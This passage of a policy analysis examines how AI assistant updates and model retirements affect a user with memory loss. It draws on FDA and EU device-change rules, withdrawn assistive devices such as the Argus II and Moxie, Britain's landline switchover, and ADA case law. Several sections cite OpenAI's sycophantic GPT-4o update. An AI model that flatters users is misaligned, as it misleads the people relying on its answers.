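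FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against low-risk products that only promote a healthy life (*General Wellness*, 2026). Claims to improve concentration, problem-solving or multitasking count as wellness claims if they don't mention a disease, but claims to restore a function impaired by disease do not. FDA's example of the latter is a prosthesis that enables amputees to walk. A cognitive prosthesis compensates for lost memory in much the same way. So "helps you stay organized" would probably keep an app outside device regulation, while "helps people with brain injuries remember their pills" could bring it inside.

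FDA also revised its guidance on software that supports medical decisions. Some of this software is exempt when doctors use it, but software that gives medical recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk functions. An app that advised Maria whether to take a missed pill would be much more likely to be regulated than one that told her to look for a letter.

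FDA has taken a similar approach to generative AI for mental health. In November 2025, its digital health advisory committee discussed products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a psychiatric condition. The chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available AI tools, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use* notes that FDA doesn't regulate most available AI mental health tools. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so there is no record of how the rules work for a product like Maria's assistant.

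In European law, whether software is a medical device also depends on the maker's purpose. The EU's Medical Device Regulation excludes general-purpose software, even when people use it in a healthcare setting. But its definition of a device includes products intended to compensate for an injury or disability, and the UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 use similar wording. A company that marketed an assistant in Europe as compensating for memory loss would find it hard to deny it was selling a device.

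Two companies could therefore sell identical assistants to identical users, and the rules would apply only to the one that advertised the medical purpose. A developer's knowledge of how people use its product strengthens its moral duty but matters much less under these rules.

### One change, step by step

Suppose a small company sells a memory-support assistant that the FDA has cleared for adults with memory loss after a brain injury. The assistant guides them through daily tasks and reminds them to take their medication. The company wants to replace its language model with a newer one that gives fuller answers.

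The company starts with a risk analysis under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The company has to work out how the change could lead to an injury. For instance, a user might ask whether she has taken her pills and get three instructions: check the box, check the log, and take the pills if both show that she hasn't. She might remember only "take the pills" and take a second dose.

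Suppose the new model gives such an answer to 2% of these questions, and 5% of the users who hear it take a second dose. The probability of a double dose is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1% per question. If 1,000 users each ask once a day, about one user a day will take a double dose.

ISO 14971 requires the company to reduce a risk through safer design if it can, then through protective measures such as alarms, and only then through warnings. This order suits Maria because she may forget a warning. The company could stop the language model from answering questions about pills and have the assistant read the answers from a log of confirmed doses.

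IEC 62304, the standard for the life cycle of medical software, covers how the company makes the change. An employee files a change request, and the company approves it and keeps records linking it to the altered software and the test results. The company also has to retest functions it didn't mean to alter. It has to record the exact version of any component it didn't develop under the standard, such as another firm's language model. It couldn't do this with a moving alias, which is a model name that the provider can redirect to a newer version.

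The company then decides whether it needs new clearance. Many moderate-risk devices reach the U.S. market through a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains that the company needs a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in the device's intended use. The test for the highest-risk devices is stricter and generally covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness.

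Under FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes to devices already on the market, a change usually needs only documentation if it only strengthens security or only returns the device to the specifications that FDA last cleared. The new language model changes how the assistant guides people through tasks, which fits neither exception, so the company probably needs a new 510(k).

Before release, the company has to show that the assistant still works for its intended users, which compatibility scores alone can't do. FDA asks companies to consider whether tests on stored data are enough or people need to use the device during testing. After release, the company collects complaints and reports of injuries. If double doses are more common than it estimated, it has to revise its risk analysis.

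### Predetermined change control plans

A company that updates its device software every few months could spend much of its time waiting for FDA clearance. In December 2022, Congress explicitly authorized FDA to approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Once FDA has authorized the plan along with the device, the company can make the listed changes without a new submission. FDA reissued its guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

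The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the company expects from it. It also states how often the company will update the device, whether updates will be automatic, and whether every user will get the same version. FDA recommends including only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test, so "improve the model" would be too vague.

In the modification protocol, the company explains how it will make and test each change. The protocol covers data, retraining, evaluation and release, and it sets the pass mark before testing begins. Developers must not use the test data to build the new version, and FDA asks how the company will keep developers from gradually learning the test set through repeated use. If a change fails and the company can't resolve the failure, it records the result and doesn't release the change.

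FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Suppose a company accepts a loss of up to two percentage points in the share of tasks that users complete. If it compared each version only with the one before, five updates could lower that share by ten points, even though each one passed. Comparing each version with the original too would block any update that brought the total loss above two points. Developers of general assistants could use the same safeguard against a persona that drifts a little with every release.

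The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the tests control those risks, how one change affects another, and the combined effect of all the changes. The combined effect is especially important for an AI assistant. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o contained several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

FDA's hypothetical examples show how strictly a company has to follow its plan. In one, the maker of a hospital monitor retrains its software and finds the software can now predict when a patient will become unstable. The plan covered only detection, so the maker needs a new submission before it can claim prediction. In another, a company makes a planned change to ventilator software but can't use the reference standard named in its protocol, so it also needs a new submission, even though FDA had approved the change itself. A company that departs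 from its plan generally breaks the law, and FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

### An illustrative plan for a memory-support assistant

A plan for the small company's assistant might begin by stating that its intended use is to guide adults with memory loss after a brain injury through daily tasks, one step at a time, and to remind them to take medication on a schedule they or a helper entered. The company would release updates at most four times a year, and all users would eventually get the same version.

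| Proposed change | Allowed in advance? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Understand slow or slurred speech better | Yes | Errors fall overall and don't rise in any group tested |
| Work on more phones | Yes | Each phone meets the plan's microphone and speaker specifications |
| Use shorter sentences | Yes | Each reply still gives one action and then stops |
| Move to a named newer snapshot of the language model | Perhaps | It passes every test in the protocol |
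| Give several steps at once by default | No | Users may lose the function they rely on |
| Let the language model judge whether a user has taken her pills | No | This removes a protection against double doses |
| Suggest a different dose | No | This is a new intended use |
| Offer the assistant to people with dementia | No | They are a new group of patients |

FDA might reject the newer snapshot because it could change thousands of behaviors at once, and the company can include only changes that it can describe and test specifically. Yet switching to a newer snapshot would affect Maria more than any other change, and it is the change that developers of general assistants make most often.

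For each allowed change, the company would run 3,000 varied medication conversations that its developers had never seen. A single wrong statement about whether the user had taken a dose would stop the release. By the rule of three, finding no errors would support the claim that the error rate is below about 0.1%.

The company would also compare how many tasks users complete with the old and new versions. Suppose they complete 72% with the old one, and the company wants to rule out a fall of more than 10 percentage points. If the versions are equally good and each person attempts one task, it would need about 250 people for each version to have an 80% chance of ruling out that fall. It could recruit fewer if each person attempted several tasks. It would report results separately for people with severe memory loss, people with aphasia and people who use the assistant alone.

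Users and anyone they chose to receive notices would get a plain message 30 days before an update, and users could keep the old version for 60 days afterwards. The company would restore the old version for everyone if reports of missed or repeated doses rose above a limit set in the plan. In its guidance, the FDA asks whether users can opt out of an update and whether the company can reverse it, but doesn't require either.

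In the impact assessment, the company would look for changes that are safe separately but not together. For example, it might shorten the assistant's sentences and also change its speech recognition. The shorter sentences might make it harder for a user to notice that the assistant had misheard the name of a medicine. The company could keep both changes if the assistant always repeated the name.

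### When another company supplies the model

The small company can keep to its plan only if it knows when its supplier changes the language model. An August 2026 FDA discussion paper described limited visibility into other companies' models as one risk, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* explains that device makers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product.

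FDA also asked about master files, which would let a model's developer give the agency information to support device makers' applications. Filing one would not authorize the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). But a file listing a model's versions and retirement dates could help the small company plan ahead.

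The paper suggests grading devices by how independently they act and how serious the medical consequences could be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the first scale, which runs from giving information, through directing a person's actions, to acting without supervision. An assistant directs Maria's actions whether it tells her to find a letter or to take a pill, but the second instruction could do her far more medical harm. A developer could use this distinction to decide which of its assistant's behaviors need the most testing.

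The paper also proposes a "competency assessment" loosely based on the training of doctors, in which benchmark tests come before confirmation in clinical use. This resembles the earlier proposal to combine automated tests with a user panel. But these are only ideas for discussion, since the paper contains 26 questions and is not even draft guidance, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*.

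### Repairs, improvements and significant changes

A device maker also has to decide whether an update is a recall or an enhancement, a distinction FDA explained in its 2014 guidance, *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements*. In a recall, a company removes or corrects a device that violates the law, so a software fix sent over the internet can be a recall even though nobody returns the device. An enhancement improves a device's performance or quality without remedying a violation. A company that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health generally has to report the correction to FDA within 10 working days.

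If GPT-4o had been a medical device, OpenAI's reversal of the sycophantic update would probably have been a recall, and a later update that only improved its writing would have been an enhancement. Distinguishing recalls from enhancements would help users of general assistants, because a company that announces only "improved responses" doesn't tell them that earlier answers may have been wrong. Maria's sister would want to know if the assistant had been giving bad advice about pills for a month. The distinction doesn't protect Maria from an enhancement that makes her routine harder, so she depends on the tests before release for that.

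In the EU, independent organizations called notified bodies review most devices above the lowest risk class. When a notified body has approved a particular device, the maker needs further approval for changes that could affect its safety, performance or conditions of use. The rule is stricter for older devices still sold under certificates issued before the current regulation. If a company significantly changes the design or intended purpose of such a device, it can no longer sell it under the old certificate. EU guidance on these devices, MDCG 2020-3, generally treats a changed algorithm as significant, but not a minor bug fix or a security update.

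The EU's AI Act has a provision similar to FDA's predetermined change control plans. If a high-risk AI system keeps learning after it goes on sale, changes that the provider defined and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. In 2023, FDA, Health Canada and the UK's device regulator published shared principles for change control plans, including that a plan should be focused, transparent and based on evidence.

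Change control rules don't oblige a company to keep a product on the market, and some companies have abandoned people with working implants. Since January 2025, EU law has generally required device makers to give at least six months' warning if they expect that ending supply could cause serious harm. That is far longer than the notice OpenAI gave before GPT-4o's final retirement. But device makers have to warn authorities, distributors and health professionals, not patients, so Maria might still not hear about it.

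### What general assistants could borrow

A developer could write down a few behaviors that it won't change without testing, such as giving one step at a time to users who have asked for this. It could set the pass mark for each test before seeing the results, as device makers do, so that nobody can lower it to meet a launch date.

Subgroup testing would also carry over to general AI assistants. FDA expects companies to check that a change works across the people a device is meant for, and lists disability among the characteristics they should consider. The developer of a general assistant has no defined patient group, but it could form subgroups from the user panel proposed earlier.

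Version notices and records would take less work. The FDA asks device makers to explain how users will see which software version produced a result. If ChatGPT showed the exact version beside each reply, Maria's sister could match a bad week to an update instead of assuming that Maria's memory had got worse. The developer could also sort complaints by version, which would help it notice a regression that affected few people.

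Other parts of device regulation fit general-purpose chatbots poorly. A device maker can test its product against a defined purpose, but people use ChatGPT for purposes as different as finding recipes and coping with grief, and no plan could list every use. Its replies to the same prompt also vary, so the developer would have to set acceptable failure rates instead of requiring identical answers.

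The pace of review is another problem. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting the time a company takes to answer the agency's questions. A review of that length would take more than half the time between GPT-5.6's release and its retirement from ChatGPT. Slower releases might suit Maria, who needs time to build a routine, but they would delay improvements for everyone else.

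### Would full regulation do more harm than good?

Treating every general assistant as a medical device could delay urgent safety fixes and drive useful tools off the market. Businesses have raised a related concern about medical products. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warned that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to helpful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that make devices and AI models, so it has an interest in lighter rules. It did support FDA's idea of grading devices by independence and consequences. The Chamber's letter was one of hundreds of comments that FDA received, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

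Device rules allow a quick return to an earlier cleared version but can delay a new safety behavior. If FDA had cleared the version of GPT-4o from before the sycophantic update, OpenAI could have gone back to it without a new submission. But OpenAI first changed the system instructions, which would have created a version that FDA hadn't cleared. An advance plan might not have covered that change. The FDA Group, a private consultancy, considers such plans unsuitable for changes that address safety issues or recalls. If the earlier version was also dangerous, users may need a new safety behavior instead.

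The worry about losing useful tools is harder to answer. A developer could respond to device rules, as it could to a demanding moral duty, by forbidding people to use its assistant as a memory aid. Maria might then lose the assistant, or keep using it with no more protection than before. The absence of regulated generative AI devices is consistent with this worry but is weak evidence for it, because the technology is new and companies may be waiting for FDA to settle its rules.

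A better division would keep full device regulation for products whose makers claim to treat or compensate for an impairment. Developers of general assistants would follow only the practices that carry over, whatever they claim about their products, so they would gain nothing by refusing to mention people like Maria. They could also fix a dangerous behavior immediately, provided they recorded the change, told users and ran the remaining tests afterwards.

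## How have other assistive devices and essential services been withdrawn?

The worst withdrawals of assistive technology have left people with nothing that does the same job, usually because the maker ran out of money. Britain's phone companies handled the move to digital landlines better, but only after some people's emergency alarms had stopped working. They now promise not to move anyone who has such an alarm until someone confirms it works on the new line. No AI developer appears to make a comparable promise when it retires a model.

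### Implants that outlasted their makers' support

The Argus II, a retinal implant made by Second Sight Medical Products, lets some blind people see patches of light and dark. Barbara Campbell had used hers for four years when it beeped and shut down as she was changing trains in the New York subway, according to Science Friday. Fierce Biotech's *Second Sight's bionic eyes have gone obsolete while still implanted, report finds* says that more than 350 people have the implant. Second Sight began to phase it out in 2019, and by early 2022 users could no longer get upgrades or repairs, which made any failure much more serious.

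One of them, Ross Doerr, said the company didn't contact any of its patients after it ran into financial trouble in 2020, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Bionic eyes*. Second Sight then merged with a company that concentrated on weight-loss implants. Its vision business, renamed Cortigent, acknowledged that layoffs had made it harder to support existing users, and MedTech Dive reported that it had seven employees. In August 2026, Second Sight's later brain implant for blind people seemed to be heading for another owner, according to Koff's *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home* (2026). After these changes, a user with a broken Argus II might not know whom to ask for help.

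Rita Leggett had had severe epilepsy since she was three and couldn't go to the supermarket alone, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. In 2010, at 49, she joined a trial of a NeuroVista brain implant that warned her when a seizure was likely. NeuroVista became insolvent in 2013, and she had to have the working implant removed. "They took away that part of me," she said later.

Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, in *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), describe her case as the first report of a lasting break in a patient's sense of agency after the removal of such an implant. In their view, the device had given her new abilities to act, which she lost when it was removed. We can't tell from one patient how common this is, but she lost more than the warnings. Similarly, Maria could lose confidence in managing her mornings as well as the prompts that get her through them.

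It is still unclear who should have looked after Leggett. In *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, Cassinadri and Ienca (2024) find a regulatory gap in what sponsors and investigators owe patients after a trial. They examine her case under theories that count the implant as part of her mind and under theories that don't. *Posttrial responsibilities to participants in neural device research* reports that most patients who benefit from a device want to keep it, and that they may need follow-up visits, new hardware and software updates to do so. Research sponsors meet these needs inconsistently.

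### What counts as abandonment

After a Royal Society meeting in 2023, a group of 11 people, two of whom had implants, tried to define when a company or research team has abandoned a patient. They searched 734 articles and found only seven that dealt with the question. *Definition of Implanted Neurological Device Abandonment* (Okun, Marjenin and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2024) presents their definition, under which any one of four failures counts as abandonment.

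| Failure | Could a model retirement meet it? |
|---|---|
| Not telling patients, as part of their consent, what plans exist for medical, technical and financial support during and after a trial | In part. People can start relying on a model without learning how long it will last or who will help them afterwards |
| Not giving reasonable support until the end of the device's labeled lifetime | Only if the developer has stated a lifetime |
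| Not dealing with an immediate need that could make the device unsafe or less effective | Yes, if the developer ignores a report that a user has stopped taking her pills since the change |
| Ending a failed trial without having covered later access in the consent, and without a reasonable effort to continue access for those who benefit | Rarely, because few users are in a trial |

These answers apply only by analogy, since the definition covers active implants. Okun and colleagues say that devices outside the body may raise some of the same issues but don't raise many of the same concerns. Several members of the group disclosed ties to companies that make implants. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* points out that work on abandonment and on duties after trials doesn't establish a universal legal rule.

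The failure involving a labeled lifetime fits ChatGPT's models least well. An implant's label gives its expected lifetime, so a patient can tell whether support has ended too soon. ChatGPT's models have no labeled lifetime for the developer to fall short of, so GPT-4o's final retirement wouldn't meet this part of the definition, despite the short notice.

Okun and colleagues start from an older definition of abandonment that comes closer to Maria's case. Under it, a clinician abandons a patient in need by ending treatment unilaterally, without adequate notice or help in finding other care. OpenAI gave no notice when it first removed GPT-4o, but it supplied GPT-5 in its place, so the comparison holds only for people who found GPT-5 inadequate. Also, unlike a clinician, who has agreed to treat a particular patient, OpenAI has made no such agreement with its users.

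Okun and colleagues argue that a research team can stop a trial responsibly, without abandoning participants, if it tells them beforehand that the trial might stop, notifies them when it does, and directs them to other treatments that meet accepted standards. They add that patients may have trouble understanding or remembering the first warning. For people with memory loss, much therefore depends on whether someone directs them to another treatment and whether that treatment works for them.

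### Cochlear implants and their replaceable parts

A cochlear implant has electrodes inside the ear and a sound processor worn outside the head. The implanted part can last for decades, but manufacturers release new processors every few years and eventually stop repairing old ones. A user whose obsolete processor breaks can often get a newer one that works with the same implant. An audiologist then adjusts it to that person's hearing, and the user may need time to get used to the sound.

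This kind of withdrawal is much gentler on users because the maker designed the processor to be replaced separately from the implant. But a new processor costs thousands of dollars, and insurers and health services differ on whether they will replace an old one, particularly if it still works. People who can't pay may be left with a working implant they can't use.

Maria would have the opposite problem. Her new model would usually cost her nothing extra, but nobody would sit with her and adjust it until it suited her.

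### Moxie

Moxie was a small blue robot that talked with children and helped them practice social skills such as taking turns and managing their emotions. Each robot cost families several hundred dollars. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing and that the robots would probably stop working within days, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024). One parent wrote, "My autistic child is devastated and I'm pissed" (*MIT Technology Review*, quoted in Longreads, 2026).

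Embodied's *Closing FAQs* explained that an investor had pulled out of a funding round at the last minute. The company offered no refunds, though it hoped to give priority to recent buyers if someone bought its assets. No staff would be left to answer questions. The company gave parents a letter to help them explain the closure to their children. It also said its terms allowed it to end the service without notice, and it was giving notice as a courtesy.

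According to the same document, families had no way to keep Moxie running without Embodied's servers. Within about two months, Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* announced free software that let a family run the robot from a computer at home. It also said that the company's servers would shut down by January 30, 2025, so the few days had become about seven weeks. Families had to install a final update before the shutdown, or the robot would stop working.

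DeSciL's *OpenMoxie*, a copy of the project's instructions, lists what survived:

- **Kept:** much of Moxie's content, including its daily missions, reading and a workout activity.
- **Lost:** some newer activities, such as Ocean Explorer and Story Maker, and the app for parents.
- **Gained:** control over the robot's schedule, a way to leave out activities a child disliked, and a tool for writing simple conversations.

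To use the software Embodied released, a parent needed a computer on the home network, a program called Docker, and a paid OpenAI account for speech recognition and chat, and had to type some commands into a terminal. Embodied gave no support and sent people with questions to a Reddit forum. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) calls the release damage control and criticizes its technical difficulty and late notice. That seems a little harsh, since the company had no money and had just produced something it had said was impossible. But the paper is right that the release left the hardest work to families.

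OpenMoxie still relies on OpenAI's models for the robot's conversations, so a child could keep the same robot and find that it talks differently after OpenAI retires a model.

Yang and colleagues showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of children upset by the shutdown, then asked who was responsible. Participants blamed the company most often, but also developers, marketers, parents and the government. They were almost evenly split on whether such a service should have to continue after its maker closes. Some opponents thought this requirement would be unrealistic for a failed business or would prolong an unhealthy attachment. This level of opposition is notable because the researchers had chosen clips that showed distress.

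Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026) studied the company's announcements and users' online reactions in *Rip Moxie*. They found that companies often design a person's first meetings with a robot carefully but give much less thought to the last ones. In Moxie's case, parents did the emotional and technical work, but an adult who lives alone, as Maria might, has no parent to type the commands.

### Britain's telephone switchover

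Phone companies in the UK are replacing the copper network, which is aging and increasingly expensive to maintain, with digital landlines that carry calls over the internet. Many older and disabled people have telecare devices, such as pendants they can press after a fall to call a monitoring center, and some of these don't work reliably on a digital line. The copper network also supplied its own power, so a basic phone or alarm could work during a power cut, while digital equipment needs electricity in the home.

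The industry led the change, and companies moved some customers who had never responded to their messages. Providers paused these forced migrations in December 2023, after serious incidents in which telecare alarms failed. Ofcom, the telecoms regulator, later fined Virgin Media for failing to protect telecare customers during its migration.

Nine companies have signed the *Public Switched Telephone Network charter*, including BT, Sky and Virgin Media O2. In the version updated in August 2025, they make five commitments:

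- They won't force anyone to migrate until they have full confidence that they are taking all possible steps to protect vulnerable people.
- They won't move a telecare user until the phone company, the telecare company or the customer confirms that a compatible alarm is working.
- Where they provide backup batteries, they will work toward more than the one hour of access to emergency calls that Ofcom requires.
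- They will work with Ofcom and the government to agree on which customers count as vulnerable.
- They will check customers they have already forced to migrate, in case some had alarms the company didn't know about.

The commitment to check each alarm is the most useful example for an AI developer, because it doesn't rely on customers reading a notice. But the customer's word is enough to pass the check, and a person with memory loss could say that her alarm works when she is thinking of the old one.

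The commitment on forced migration is also narrower than it sounds. Under the charter's technical notes, a migration counts as forced only if the customer must do something to keep her telecare devices fully working, hasn't engaged with the process, and has used the landline in the past 12 months. A woman with dementia and no telecare alarm could ignore every letter and still fall outside the definition. Companies may also resume forced migrations once they have reassessed their processes and meet the charter's commitments, even if nobody has yet agreed who is vulnerable.

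The charter is clearer about responsibility when several companies are involved. Phone companies often lease lines from a network operator or a wholesaler, but according to the notes, the phone company "retains ultimate responsibility" for the customer. By the same logic, a small firm whose memory app runs on OpenAI's model would have to check that its users could cope with a new model, which it could do only if OpenAI gave it enough time.

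#### The January 2027 deadline

BT moved the deadline for switching customers to digital landlines from December 2025 to January 31, 2027, partly because telecare users were difficult to move, according to Silicon UK's *BT Extends Deadline For PSTN Switch To Digital Landlines*. Openreach, which runs most of the country's phone lines, then tested a telecare migration service in which its engineers moved more than a thousand customers with alarms. Openreach (2025) announced that it would offer the service nationwide from October that year.

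The new date still stands. The consumer group Which? cites Ofcom's estimate that 5.2 million residential customers, or 27%, were on the old network in December 2024. ISPreview's *Openreach Says No BIG BANG in Jan 2027* (2026) reports that 1.9 million lines were left by June 2026. Companies would have had to switch about 57,000 lines a week to move them all by the deadline. An Openreach manager said there would be no "big bang" on February 1, which suggests that the remaining lines won't all go dead overnight.

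The extra time has helped engineers more than it has raised public awareness. Age UK's *Landline Switch-Off* (2026) describes a survey in which 58.7% of adults over 50 didn't know about the switch-off, a figure that had hardly changed in two years. Phonely, the phone company that commissioned the survey, may benefit from public concern. Still, the result is a poor sign for any plan that depends on announcements, since this one had been running for years.

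BT warned in June 2026 that customers who don't respond to its messages may have their phone or broadband service disrupted, according to Holt Parish Council's *BT's Don't Put Off the Switch Campaign* (2026). Some of those customers will have forgotten the messages or been unable to understand them, though disrupting their service may be unavoidable when a network is closing.

### Registers of people who need priority

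A company can check on vulnerable customers only if it knows who they are. In Britain, energy suppliers and the companies that run local power networks each keep a Priority Services Register. Customers can join free by phone or online, and the companies generally rely on what customers tell them about their needs. Eligible customers include people of pension age, disabled people, people with long-term medical conditions, families with young children, and anyone who relies on electrical medical equipment.

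Members can get advance notice of planned power cuts, priority help in an emergency, and information in a format they can use. They can have bills sent to a relative or carer, and agree on a password so they can recognize a genuine caller. The register doesn't guarantee an uninterrupted supply, so a person with a breathing machine still needs a backup.

Several of these services would suit Maria. Her sister could receive the notices, and a password would help Maria tell a real call from a fraud. But she would first have to hear about the register, recognize herself in its description and ask to join. The register therefore tends to miss people who are isolated, don't think of themselves as disabled, or don't want to tell a company that they are. People who change supplier usually also have to make sure that the new one has registered them.

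The phone companies had the same problem with telecare. Local councils and alarm companies often knew who had a device, but the phone companies didn't. The charter's notes describe government efforts to get councils to share this information. The Local Government Association's *Digital switchover* reported in May 2025 that only about 42% of the relevant authorities had answered a survey of their preparations, so the councils' own readiness is only partly known. An AI developer that set up its own register would probably miss many people too, and would have no council to ask who they are.

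### Notice before a drug disappears

In the United States, a company that plans to stop making certain drugs has to tell the FDA and give its reason at least six months in advance, or as soon as it can if that isn't possible. The rule covers drugs that support or sustain life and drugs for debilitating conditions, among others. The FDA publishes the information and passes it to organizations of doctors and patients, who can look for alternatives or stretch the remaining supply.

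FDA can't make a company keep producing a drug. If the company doesn't give notice that it is stopping, FDA can send it a letter and publish the letter, but the law sets no fine. So the notice requirement protects patients mainly by giving others time to act for them. A person with dementia doesn't have to follow the news about her medicine, because her doctor or pharmacist can follow it for her.

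The same six months' notice would hardly be possible at the pace of ChatGPT's releases. GPT-5.6 wasn't yet public six months before its retirement date, so OpenAI would have had to announce the retirement before releasing the model, or keep the model for longer.

### Comparing the withdrawals

| What people lost | Notice | Substitute | Support | Funding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argus II support | One user says the company contacted nobody | None equivalent | Repairs and upgrades ended | The company nearly ran out of money | Some people have dead or obsolete implants |
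| NeuroVista implant | The trial ended with the company | None equivalent | Inconsistent after trials of this kind | The company became insolvent | At least one patient had a lasting loss |
| Old cochlear processors | Usually in advance | A newer processor | An audiologist adjusts it | Insurer, health service or user | Most can keep hearing if someone pays |
| Moxie's servers | "Within days", then about seven weeks | OpenMoxie, with fewer activities | A forum and written instructions | Families paid for chat | Families with technical help kept part of the robot |
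| UK copper landlines | Several years | A digital line and a compatible alarm | Checks and engineers' visits | Mostly phone companies, councils and users | Alarms failed, then companies paused and added checks |

Money explains much of the difference. Second Sight, NeuroVista and Embodied all failed when they could no longer pay for support, and a company that is out of money is unlikely to keep its promises. OpenAI and Anthropic usually retire models while they are still in business and have a newer one to offer, so they have less excuse for a sudden withdrawal. But if either company failed, Maria could lose her assistant, her stored memories and any promised support on the same day.

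BT and Virgin Media had funding, a replacement service and years to prepare, but telecare alarms still failed after some customers moved to digital landlines. The companies later began checking that the new arrangement worked for each person.

### Where the comparisons fail

*Building resilience when neural implants are abandoned* explains that neural implants form long-term connections with the brain, spinal cord or nerves, and that removing one can cause irreversible harm. A person whose implant no longer works may have to choose between surgery and keeping useless hardware in the body. Maria can close an app without facing that choice. This difference is a good reason for stricter duties toward implant patients, including a duty to pay for removal.

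But the surgery was only part of the harm to Leggett. She also lost the warnings that had let her act, and a tool outside the body can matter in the same way. Sandberg's *Your eyes will be discontinued* compares the Argus II with other "smart" products that stop working when their makers end support. The comparison with Maria is therefore weak when it concerns physical danger but stronger when it concerns lost ability.

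The case for treating OpenAI as a utility is poor. A household usually can't choose a different power network, and a regulator can require the company that runs it to look after vulnerable customers in return for that position. The company can recover the cost through everyone's bills. ChatGPT has several rivals, and no regulator licenses it. A user who dislikes an update can try Claude or Gemini the same afternoon.

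Maria can't easily compare rival assistants or learn to use a new one, though, so in practice she may have little more choice than a customer with one power network. Her difficulty, unlike the customer's, comes from her impairment as well as from the market, so breaking up or regulating the AI companies wouldn't remove it, but helping her switch might.

A telecare alarm is also much easier to check than an assistant. An engineer can press the pendant and hear whether the monitoring center answers, but one visit isn't enough to check an assistant's patience. An AI developer that copied the landline rule would have to observe over several days whether the user completes a few important tasks, and keep the old model available until the user completes them or has an adequate alternative.

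## What do disability and consumer law require?

No law in the United States, the UK or the European Union clearly stops a developer from retiring the model Maria uses, and no court appears to have ruled on the question. Disability law gives her a stronger claim to assistance with the change than to continued access to the old model. EU consumer law entitles her to notice of harmful changes and lets her end her contract, but ending it would not help her much because she needs the service.

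### Does the Americans with Disabilities Act cover ChatGPT?

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) is the main U.S. law against disability discrimination. Title III, which covers private businesses that serve the public, bans discrimination in the services of "any place of public accommodation", such as a restaurant or a bank (U.S. Code, *Prohibition of discrimination by public accommodations*). Courts disagree about whether a business that exists only online is a "place".

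Four federal appeals courts (the Third, Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits) require some link to a physical location for Title III of the Americans with Disabilities Act to apply, according to Ruddy's *Websites Apps Accessibility and Extraterritoriality Under Title III* (2019). The law firm Ogletree Deakins says the First and Seventh Circuits don't. In 2019 the Supreme Court declined to review a Ninth Circuit ruling that Domino's had to make its website and app accessible. Domino's has restaurants, though, and Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Passes On Domino's ADA Website Case* (2019) points out that the Court would need a case about a web-only or app-only business to settle the disagreement.

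Lower courts have continued to disagree. In September 2024 a federal judge in New York held that Title III doesn't apply to the website of an online-only coffee company, as Crowell's *What Is a “Place”?* (2024) explains. A Minnesota federal court held that it does apply to another web-only business, according to Launey (2025).

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, where the Ninth Circuit's rule applies in federal court. A California appeals court also refused in 2022 to extend the ADA to online-only shops, according to Troutman Pepper (2022). If Maria sued there, she would probably lose before the court considered her memory. She would have a better chance against a bank that has physical branches and offers its customers the same assistant.

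### Would the ADA require the old model?

If a court decided that Title III does cover ChatGPT, OpenAI would have to make reasonable modifications to its "policies, practices, or procedures" when a disabled person needs them to use the service, unless they would fundamentally alter the service. Maria might ask OpenAI to keep GPT-5.6 available to her after December 23.

The closest case involves A.L., an autistic visitor to Disney World who, according to his mother, could not deviate from routine. LexisNexis' *Florida Federal Judge Finds Disney's Accommodation To Autistic Park Patron Satisfied ADA* (2016) reports that he had to go around a park in one direction and stop at the same places in the same order. Disney had given visitors like him a card for its faster lines, then replaced it with a card that gave them a time to come back.

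In 2016, a judge ruled for Disney, finding that A.L. could experience the park much as other guests did, even though he had received more generous help in the past (Disability Scoop, *Judge Tosses Disability Access Suit Against Disney*). An appeals court partly reversed her decision. Justia's *A.L. v. Walt Disney Parks and Resorts US, Inc* (2018) explains that the new card did not address his alleged need to follow a set order, or his inability to wait for a ride even when he didn't have to stand in line. The case returned to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, where A.L. asked for unlimited use of the faster lines or something similar. The court ruled for Disney after a trial in 2020.

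The appeals court's decision helps Maria because the court recognized that dependence on a routine might require a modification. The rest of the case doesn't help her, because Disney could replace an arrangement that had worked for A.L. with a less generous one, and he still had to show that the modification he wanted was necessary and reasonable.

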